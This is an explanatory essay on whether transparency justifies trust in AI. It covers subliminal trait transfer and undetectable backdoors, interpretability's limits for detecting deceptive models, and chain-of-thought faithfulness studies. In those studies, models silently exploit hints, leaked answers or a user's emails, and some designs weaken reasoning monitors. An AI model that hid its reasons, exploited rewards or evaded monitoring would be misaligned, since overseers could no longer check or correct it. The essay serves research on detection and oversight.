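Some people want full disclosure to make sure that a model has no hidden trait, such as a bias that someone put there deliberately. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that looks innocent.

Researchers gave one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt saying that it loved owls. This copy, the teacher, then continued lists of numbers, and a filter removed any answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers in the right format. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model answered "owl" about 12 per cent of the time. The student gave that answer more than 60 per cent of the time, although it had been trained only on numbers. Students of a teacher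 without the owl prompt showed no such change.

The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Cloud and colleagues used a version of the larger GPT-4.1 that had been trained on insecure computer code and, as a side effect, had started giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They had it write numbers too, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers. Language models that the researchers asked to find the trait in the training data could not detect it.

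The effect appeared when the teacher and student started from the same base model, and mostly disappeared when they didn't. For example, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher didn't reliably affect a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a coded message about owls that any reader could learn to decipher.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount $d$, and let $J$ be the matrix that says how the model's outputs on some input change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

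$$s = \eta J^{\top} J d$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. How far this moves the student in the teacher's direction depends on

$$s \cdot d = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the input is. Training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers therefore tends to make it more like the teacher in general, including in its animal preferences. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces the first $J$ and the gap in outputs also reflects the different starting points, so the result can be negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a more careful version of this argument for a single small training step. Real training takes many steps, so the proof helps explain the experimental results but doesn't guarantee them.

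Someone who inspected every number in the student's training data would have found nothing wrong. But full disclosure would also have shown that a model instructed to love owls wrote the numbers, and anyone who read that would have known what to look for. The experiment is therefore a good reason to disclose which models produced synthetic data, as well as the data itself. This wouldn't have helped if the teacher's makers had been unaware of its trait, since they would have recorded only the name of an apparently ordinary model.

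Asking the student model about its favourite animal revealed the trait at once, without any disclosure, but someone had to think to ask. Some planted traits are harder to expose. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant behaviour in certain kinds of network so that no efficient inspection will find it, even with complete access to the weights.

These results show that full disclosure isn't enough to rule out hidden traits. Trust could still require disclosure, but the results weaken one reason for demanding it, the desire to be certain that nothing is hidden. A standard that required such certainty would rule out trust in any AI system, including OLMo 3 and Apertus. People who trust those models have to accept some remaining risk, and to judge it they need evidence about how the models behave and who built them.

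## Whether seeing inside a model gives understanding

A person can have all of a model's weights, code and training data and still not know how it will answer the next question. She can find out by running her copy, but anyone using a chatbot can also find out by asking. To understand the model, she would need to know why it gives its answers well enough to predict what it would do in cases she hasn't tried.

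Reading a small model is enough to understand it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a five-term scoring rule that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A person gets one point for having at least two earlier arrests and one for being 18 to 24 on release, and loses a point for being 40 or over. The other two terms add points for further facts about earlier arrests. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests and no points from those other terms scores 2, a risk of 73.1 per cent. At 30 he would score 1 (50 per cent), and at 45 he would score 0 (26.9 per cent). Anyone who has read the rule can work this out in their head, and can also see that it ignores whether he has a job.

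Reading the weights of a ten-billion-weight network at one per second, without stopping, would take about 317 years. The reader would learn very little, because a single weight usually has a slight effect on many answers and no meaning of its own. The difficulty is partly one of size. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) points out that a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, is a standard example of an interpretable model, but that a tree with a thousand nodes is arguably no easier to understand than other models.

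### Models that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions such as bail and parole should use models that people can read. She objects to the usual alternative, which is to keep the black box and build a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model matched the first exactly, nobody would need the first. If it doesn't, it is wrong in some cases, and a user can't tell whether hers is one of them.

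This conclusion is a little too strong, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. An insurer may be correct when it tells a driver that its software would have charged her less if she had driven less at night, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about how the software sets prices. Rudin has a better argument against explaining a model with a second model that reaches the same predictions in a different way. Suppose a tool uses only age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. A second model could attribute the tool's predictions to race and still match most of them. Rudin suspects that ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, which may not use race. If she is right, ProPublica's analysis didn't establish why COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants.

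Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin disputes this with a model that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, and this is all of it:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
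3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two have similar error rates on the Florida data. CORELS finds such short lists by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

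Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 per cent for a model with three factors. A short model is also easy to challenge. The first rule predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those who have never committed an offence. A defence lawyer would notice this quickly, but the same pattern could stay hidden among 130 factors for years.

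Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement, though. Perhaps nothing predicts arrests very well from this kind of data, in which case a crude rule would do almost as well as any other method. Rudin's experience with New York's electricity grid is more persuasive. When her team tried to predict failures, switching algorithms on the same data changed performance by at most 1 per cent. But because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

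Rudin makes her strongest claim about structured data, in which each entry already has a meaning, such as an age or a number of arrests. A language model works on tokens, whose meaning depends on the words around them, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can summarise a contract or answer a patient's question. Her proposed law would forbid a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so it would not affect most uses of language models. It would be relevant to a bank that used a chatbot to score loan applicants. The bank should first test whether a table of points predicts repayment just as well, and if it does, the bank has little justification for using the chatbot.

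### What people do with what they can see

The case for readable models also depends on people using them well. Two studies from 2021, which predate today's chatbots, cast doubt on whether they do.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports several experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Some participants saw the model's formula while others saw only its predictions, and the number of features the model used also varied. Participants who saw the formula of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload, since someone busy following the arithmetic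 may not notice that an apartment is unusual.

Predicting a model's output is evidently a different skill from knowing when the output is wrong. A person who applies the points rule for released prisoners perfectly still can't tell when it is wrong about a particular man unless she knows something about him.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked participants to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations of the AI's recommendations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

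People respond to language models in much the same way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model's answers included explanations, participants relied more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check a source, and they can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, but an explanation that is merely fluent gives them nothing to check and no warning of an error.

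These were short tasks, and a specialist with more time might do better. Ferrario and Loi treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. They say that explainability fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that a system is trustworthy and people monitor the system less because of that belief. In the experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's output without giving them better grounds for accepting it. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explainability can contribute to a doctor's justified trust in a medical AI. They think it might contribute to the public's trust in the doctor and the AI as a pair, because a patient has more reason to trust the pair if the doctor doesn't trust the AI completely. That is plausible if the explanations help the doctor catch mistakes, but the patient is worse off if they only make the doctor more likely to accept the AI's output,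 as they did with the participants.

### What researchers extract from a trained network

Researchers who want to understand a language model rather than replace it with something simpler have to look for structure in a network that nobody designed line by line. As the model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers, and researchers try to work out which patterns in the list correspond to which concepts.

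A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect one concept the researcher has chosen, such as whether a prompt is a test. Sparse dictionary learning breaks the model's internal activity into recurring components without using concepts chosen in advance, but researchers then have to work out what each component represents. Attribution graphs link these components to trace which ones led to a particular answer.

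Probes can be misleading because a model may contain information that it doesn't use. If a probe detects from a model's activity that a passage is in Spanish, this doesn't show that the information affects the next word. To find out, researchers have to change the pattern the probe detected, leave the rest of the model alone, and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a striking set of interventions in 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the model's internal state at layer $\ell$, written $h_\ell$, would affect its state at the final layer. They averaged this effect over a thousand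 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Averaging reduces the influence of any one prompt. The researchers then multiply $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into word scores, as the model does at its last layer. This gives a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model output.

In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to the predicted one in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku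 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They could also watch a calculation happen. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. The number 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 followed a few layers later, and 49 came last.

This understanding is real but limited. The researchers could predict what the model would do in a situation it had never encountered. For these questions, they were right more often than not, while a random guess would rarely have been right. But the researchers had found only the intermediate results of the calculation, and the lens reveals little about how the model gets from one to the next.

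### Where the result stops

The researchers found many computations that don't depend on the patterns their lens detects. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French. Asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, it answered "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared on the lens's list in every case, so an observer couldn't have known from the list that the word mattered for some tasks and not others.

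The patterns also account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity. Each corresponds to a single token, so the lens can miss a concept that takes several words to name. The lists are also mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. He and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. They reproduced the core findings but not those on arithmetic or planning rhymes, perhaps because they made mistakes or because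 Qwen is a weaker model.

Their results on questions with an unstated step were ambiguous. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might first identify France and then look up its capital. But if its patterns for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, swapping "France" for "China" might change the answer directly, even without an intermediate step. In Anthropic's models, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence of two steps. In Qwen, swapping the answer was always more effective. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer may have been too easy, but for now the evidence for two steps comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

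The replication was possible because anyone can download Qwen's weights. Access to the weights lets outsiders try to understand the model and check the developer's reported findings, but it doesn't give them understanding by itself.

### Whether inspection can rule out deception

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability research has to progress before AI systems become much more powerful. Developers don't know how their models work, so they can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people, and a deceptive model might behave well during tests. He wanted something like a brain scan for models, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

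Nanda responded to such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agreed that the research was worth doing, but doubted that either inspection or testing would be reliable enough to show that a very capable model isn't deceptive. Interpretability tools are error-prone, and a tool that misses some concepts can't establish that a concept is absent. He recommended using the tools as one layer of protection among several, so that one method might catch what another had missed.

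The two men disagree less about the value of interpretability than about how reliable it can become, and the 2026 result partly supports each of them. When Anthropic's researchers gave a model fabricated search results, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "injection", which the model's reply did not necessarily include. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read.) An investigator who saw those words would know what to look into. Nanda says in his commentary that he would not have thought of that explanation himself, and he expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses. He also expects many false alarms, and wouldn't be surprised if the lens were no help in a given investigation.

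An empty list is much less informative than an alarming one. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these patterns is enough, because training might have reinforced a bad behaviour so often that it became automatic, like continuing a passage in Spanish. The company whose chief executive set the 2027 goal has therefore published a reason to doubt that this tool can meet it. Nanda's position looks stronger for now, though a better tool could change that.

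Inspection, like testing, is therefore better at justifying distrust than at establishing trust. But the two fail in different ways. If a model recognises a test and behaves well, inspection may still find the word "fake" on its list. A company deciding whether to release a model therefore has a strong reason to do both.

### Explanations that fail between ideal partners

Even if engineers understood a model completely, they would still have to explain it to the people who use it. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that an explanation can fail even when both sides are honest, want it to succeed and communicate perfectly.

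In their mathematical model, the explainer knows $N_R$ concepts and wants to explain one that the listener doesn't know. They share $N_K$ of the others, but neither knows which. At each step the explainer tries one concept, and as soon as it is one that the listener knows, he can connect it to the new idea and the explanation succeeds. The expected number of steps is

$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

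If the explainer knows 300 concepts and shares 10 of them, he needs about 27 steps on average.

Each step also takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common than they had hoped. Suppose that beforehand they think every possible amount of overlap is equally likely. The first attempt then has a one in two chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a one in three chance, and after $k$ failures the chance is

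$$\frac{1}{k+2}$$

Suppose a successful explanation is worth ten times the effort of an attempt. After nine failures, the next attempt has only a one in eleven chance of succeeding, so it is rational to stop. If 10 out of 300 concepts are shared, the first nine attempts will all fail about 73 per cent of the time, even though there were shared concepts to connect the idea to.

In some ways the model makes explanation too easy. The listener accepts any chain of connections, however long, and the explainer can move from any concept to any other. In another way it makes explanation too hard, because the explainer never asks the listener what she knows. In one example from Truong and colleagues, an engineer tries to explain to a doctor a system that combines the outputs of many decision trees. He starts with the mathematics when he should have compared the system to getting a second opinion.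 He could have learned this by asking her how doctors deal with uncertain diagnoses. A single question can eliminate hundreds of concepts, and people who explain things for a living ask such questions constantly.

Truong and colleagues also conclude that explanation gets harder as the explainer's knowledge grows. This follows only if the number of concepts the explainer shares with the listener stays the same. If an AI system knows 3,000 concepts and shares 100 of them with the user, it needs about 30 steps, hardly more than before. A language model trained on a vast range of text probably shares more concepts with a doctor than most engineers do.

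The word "inevitable" in the title is also too strong. Someone who can't get an explanation may reject the advice, or may rely on it because the system has a good record, as Truong and colleagues recommend. Their model does give a reason not to insist that every user understand every output. Doctors and patients have limited time, and some explanations aren't worth the time they take.

A more serious difficulty is the model's assumption that the explainer knows the real reason and gives it. The listener is satisfied once the new idea connects to something she already believes, and a false explanation can make that connection as easily as a true one. Truong and colleagues worry that language models are particularly good at producing convincing false explanations, and that people who are convinced will ask for fewer explanations in future.

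## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Unlike a model's weights, a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought (CoT), is in ordinary language and appears to explain the answer it comes with. A doctor who knows nothing about machine learning can read how a patient's symptoms rule out one disease after another. Researchers often treat this text as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it reviewed (38 per cent) presented CoT as a way of making a model interpretable, compared with an average of 25 per cent across all the papers it reviewed.

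However, the trace is itself an output, and the way a model generates it does not guarantee that it describes the computation that produced the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may have determined its answer before producing the reasoning, which then only justifies the answer. People also justify choices with reasons that did not lead to them, as the choice-blindness experiments showed.

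Training doesn't necessarily make traces accurate. If developers reward a model only for correct final answers, its reward is the same whether or not the trace is accurate. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers trained it without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its traces mixed languages and were hard to read. Rewarding good traces could make the problem worse, because raters can tell whether a trace looks sensible but not whether it shows how the model reached its answer. Anthropic (2025) says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report released with the model, that it has continued not to train on the chain of thought. This avoids teaching the model to write traces that please raters, but it doesn't make the traces accurate.

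### Faithful, plausible and incomplete traces

Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's debts and her postcode. Its reasoning trace is faithful if it gives both reasons, incomplete if it gives only the debts, and merely plausible if it instead cites her short employment history, which made no difference. Whether an incomplete trace is good enough depends on what the reader needs to find out. The applicant could still use one that gives only the debts, since paying them off might change the decision, but a regulator looking for discrimination would want to know about the postcode.

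A reader can't tell these traces apart by reading them, because all three could be equally well written. Researchers have to find out separately what influenced the answer and then check whether the trace mentions it.

### The hint experiment

The standard way of doing this has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
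3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

If 40 answers out of 100 change to the hinted option and 10 of those 40 traces acknowledge the hint, the score is 25 per cent. The test depends on the comparison in step 3, which provides evidence that the hint affected the answer, although a few answers would have changed anyway.

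Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known version in 2025 as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen's team found scores of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, the models acknowledged this in their traces less than 2 per cent of the time.

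Young then ran the experiment on 12 models with public weights. The scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher. Traces acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those stating that the model had given the hinted answer before.

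These percentages are less exact than they look. Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly double the earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the standard for counting them as acknowledged was looser. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, also failed to reproduce the original DeepSeek-R1 results. Another language model judges whether each trace relies on the hint, and the choice of judge made a large difference. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the score was close to the one Chen and colleagues published, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same traces to be much more faithful. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

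The Redwood post covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic had said in earlier system cards that its newer models rarely used such hints, which made the test uninformative. The post found that all 30 models still followed hints, though less often when the hints were wrong. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them. But OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of these models' traces, so the full traces may contain acknowledgments that the summaries left out.

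In all 30 models, traces acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. Part of this gap exists because a model given a correct hint may solve the question by itself on the second attempt. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help, the median gap fell from 34 percentage points to 19. This pattern is mildly reassuring for someone worried about bad advice, but less so for someone relying on test scores, because a model that silently copies a leaked answer looks more skilled than it is.

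### Influences outside the question

Exam questions with a professor's opinion inserted are unusual in real use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning traces with ordinary prompts too, though at relatively low rates. A more realistic danger is that an assistant with access to a user's emails will tell the user what they want to hear.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the written reasoning of 15 open-weight models shows how they reached their answers. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives information about the user's political views, either in her message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of her emails. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning recorded a decision to tailor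 the answer to her views.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the same words came from a tool rather than a message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, so even a model as open as OLMo can leave what shaped an answer out of its traces. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer her views from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated them.

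The measure is strict, because a trace that mentions the user's politics but doesn't state a decision to act on them counts as a failure. Still, a user who asks for neutral advice would want to know that the answer depended on her emails, and in many of these cases she would not have learned that from the trace.

### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment treats incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model does many computations in parallel, and a few sentences can't describe them all. They tested three small models and found that many traces that omitted the hint had still helped produce the answer. For example, replacing the trace with three dots sometimes changed the answer, which wouldn't happen if the model weren't using the trace.

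They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it rose to nearly 90 per cent for one model, though it stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. They take the increase as evidence that many traces were merely incomplete. But any chance above zero grows with repetition. If each trace has probability $q$ of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

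$$1-(1-q)^{16}$$

This reaches 90 per cent when $q$ is only about 13 per cent. A user who read one trace would then miss the hint about seven times out of eight. With two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

Their first result is stronger, but it doesn't remove the worry. A hint can steer the reasoning toward one option, and the reasoning can then produce the answer. The reader sees the argument that led to the conclusion, but not why it went that way. For the loan applicant, that reason might be the most important fact about the decision.

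### Tasks that need written steps

The best argument that written reasoning shows how an answer was reached is that models need it for difficult work. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down and read it back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. If a model could do 50 steps in a row without writing and a problem needed 1,000, it would have to write at least 19 intermediate tokens. The answer would depend on those tokens, but a person might not be able to understand them.

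METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this idea in 2025. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* describes giving three models maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as solving a brainteaser in an email and adding four to the result. A correct answer therefore meant the model had almost certainly used the clue.

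METR examined 21,272 traces in which the clue was too complicated for the model to work out without writing. Only three plausibly failed both to show the main steps and to mention the clue. This standard is more generous than the one in the hint experiment, because a trace passes even if it shows the calculation but claims that the numbers came from a dream. An attentive reader would still notice that something was wrong. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and the prompt may have made the traces more open.

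Traces could reveal that a model had used a clue even when they didn't mention using it. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the traces without seeing the clues and correctly flagged 99.3 per cent of those in which a clue had been used. It also wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. If only one trace in 1,000 involved a clue, about 38 of every 39 flags would be false alarms. A company could use such a detector to choose which traces to investigate, but could not rely on it alone to decide whether a model had misbehaved.

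In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. When a hint stated an answer outright, GPT-5.5 chose that answer without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. When the hint required a calculation, this gap was no more than about five points for any model, and models that followed the hint wrote out the calculation. They may have been unable to do the calculation without writing it out, so the result doesn't show whether models would hide a difficult calculation if they could.

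The boundary between easy and hard also differs between models. When hints required multiplying large numbers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could use them without writing anything down, but most of the other models could not. As models improve, they may do more of their work without writing it down.

Traces are therefore more useful for detecting some problems than others. A plan to sabotage a large software project probably takes many steps, and an investigator has a good chance of finding some of them in the trace. But a model can mark down an applicant because of her surname, flatter a user or favour its owner's investment funds without writing down any steps. These simple influences matter a great deal in everyday decisions, and a clean trace is weak evidence that they are absent.

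### New designs and summarised traces

Reasoning traces may become less informative, even on hard tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers are less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of "looped Transformers" in Astra. This design runs the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more steps before it writes. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning traces monitorable.

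Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose that developers report how much sequential computation their models can do without writing anything down. Engineers can calculate this from a model's design before training it. In open-weight models, it has grown only slowly in recent years. Outsiders could use the figure to see whether a new design made written reasoning less necessary, but not whether a particular piece of written reasoning showed how the model reached its answer.

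Many users never see the original trace. According to the Redwood post, recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested provide only a summary. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the raw trace. It also wanted to monitor the trace without training it to suit users. That last reason is a good one, and Anthropic avoids training on traces for the same reason. A company that doesn't publish raw traces because of competition could still show them to an auditor in confidence.

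A summary of a model's reasoning can omit the sentence that shows how it reached its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched for words related to the hint. In 55.4 per cent, the words appeared in the raw reasoning trace but not in the final answer, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. A keyword search is crude, and a final answer isn't a summary of the trace, but the result shows how much a short text for users can leave out. Customers who see only summaries can't check Anthropic's claim that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model goes on to do.

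### Whether trust requires a trace

People can have good reason to trust a system that provides no trace, such as a diagnostic network with a good enough record. But a good record doesn't show that a trace is faithful. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared the earlier steps a model relied on with the steps the text implied it should need. They found only weak or inconsistent links between faithfulness and correct answers.

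Access to traces is therefore helpful but not necessary, and it helps only while the traces remain informative about the reader's concern. A company that lets a model work unsupervised for hours has a strong reason to insist on raw traces, since they may be the easiest way to notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. A bank worried about prejudice would learn more by adapting the first half of the hint experiment. It can submit the same application under two surnames and see whether the decision changes, without reading any traces.

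## Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Suppose the bank submits the same application under two surnames and gets one approval and one refusal. The surname may have made the difference, but the model might also have given different decisions if the same application had been submitted twice. To tell which, the bank has to submit each version several times, and it helps to know where the variation comes from. Some of it is deliberate, and most of the rest comes from the way computers add numbers or from changes to the system between requests.

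### Deliberate sampling

A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax formula turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities at temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens are possible, "approve", "refer" and "refuse", and that their logits are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then:

| Temperature | approve | refer | refuse |
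|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most probable token instead, a method called greedy decoding. Developers often prefer sampling because greedy decoding can produce dull, repetitive text.

The software samples by drawing a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 gives "approve", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "refer", and anything higher gives "refuse". A fixed calculation produces these numbers from a starting number called the seed, so they aren't truly random, and anyone who records the seed can in principle repeat the sample exactly. Doing so on a busy server takes some care, because the software may use the random numbers in a different order when it handles different requests together. *LLM-42* (Gond,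 Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, avoids this problem by computing each request's random numbers from that request's own seed.

But the seed fixes only the random draws. If the draw is 0.6651 and the probability of "approve" falls from 0.6652 to 0.6650, the decision changes from "approve" to "refer". Exact repetition therefore also requires the model to compute identical probabilities each time, which it doesn't do on most servers.

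### Sums that depend on their order

Computers do these calculations in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, shows what can go wrong:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first line, the huge number uses up all the available digits, so the 0.1 is lost. The order of addition therefore affects the result. The lab added the same eight numbers in different orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer of zero.

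A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same total every time, so this doesn't yet explain why outputs vary. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, and the results were identical to the last bit. According to the lab, the operations that a model normally uses to generate text don't depend on which of the GPU's thousands of parallel calculations finishes first, although many engineers had blamed that unpredictable order for the variation.

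### How other people's requests change the answer

The order of addition changes because servers handle requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each GPU core can do a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and combines the partial totals.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is exactly 1,242. One core working from left to right gets 1,234, rounds it to 1,230, and loses the other two fours in the same way. If two cores share the work, the first adds 1,230 and 4 and again gets 1,230, but the second adds 4 and 4 to get 8. Their total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

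If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give exactly the same answers. But a user can't see or control other people's requests, so the variation looks random to her. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. The size of the batch alters the rounding, but the content of the other requests doesn't leak into her answer.

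The rounding usually doesn't change the output, because one token is much more probable than the others. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives an example where it does. After "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", a model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so greedy decoding picks "eggs". If the numbers were added in a slightly different order, "butter" could become the more probable token. The model would then write "butter", and the rest of the recipe could change too.

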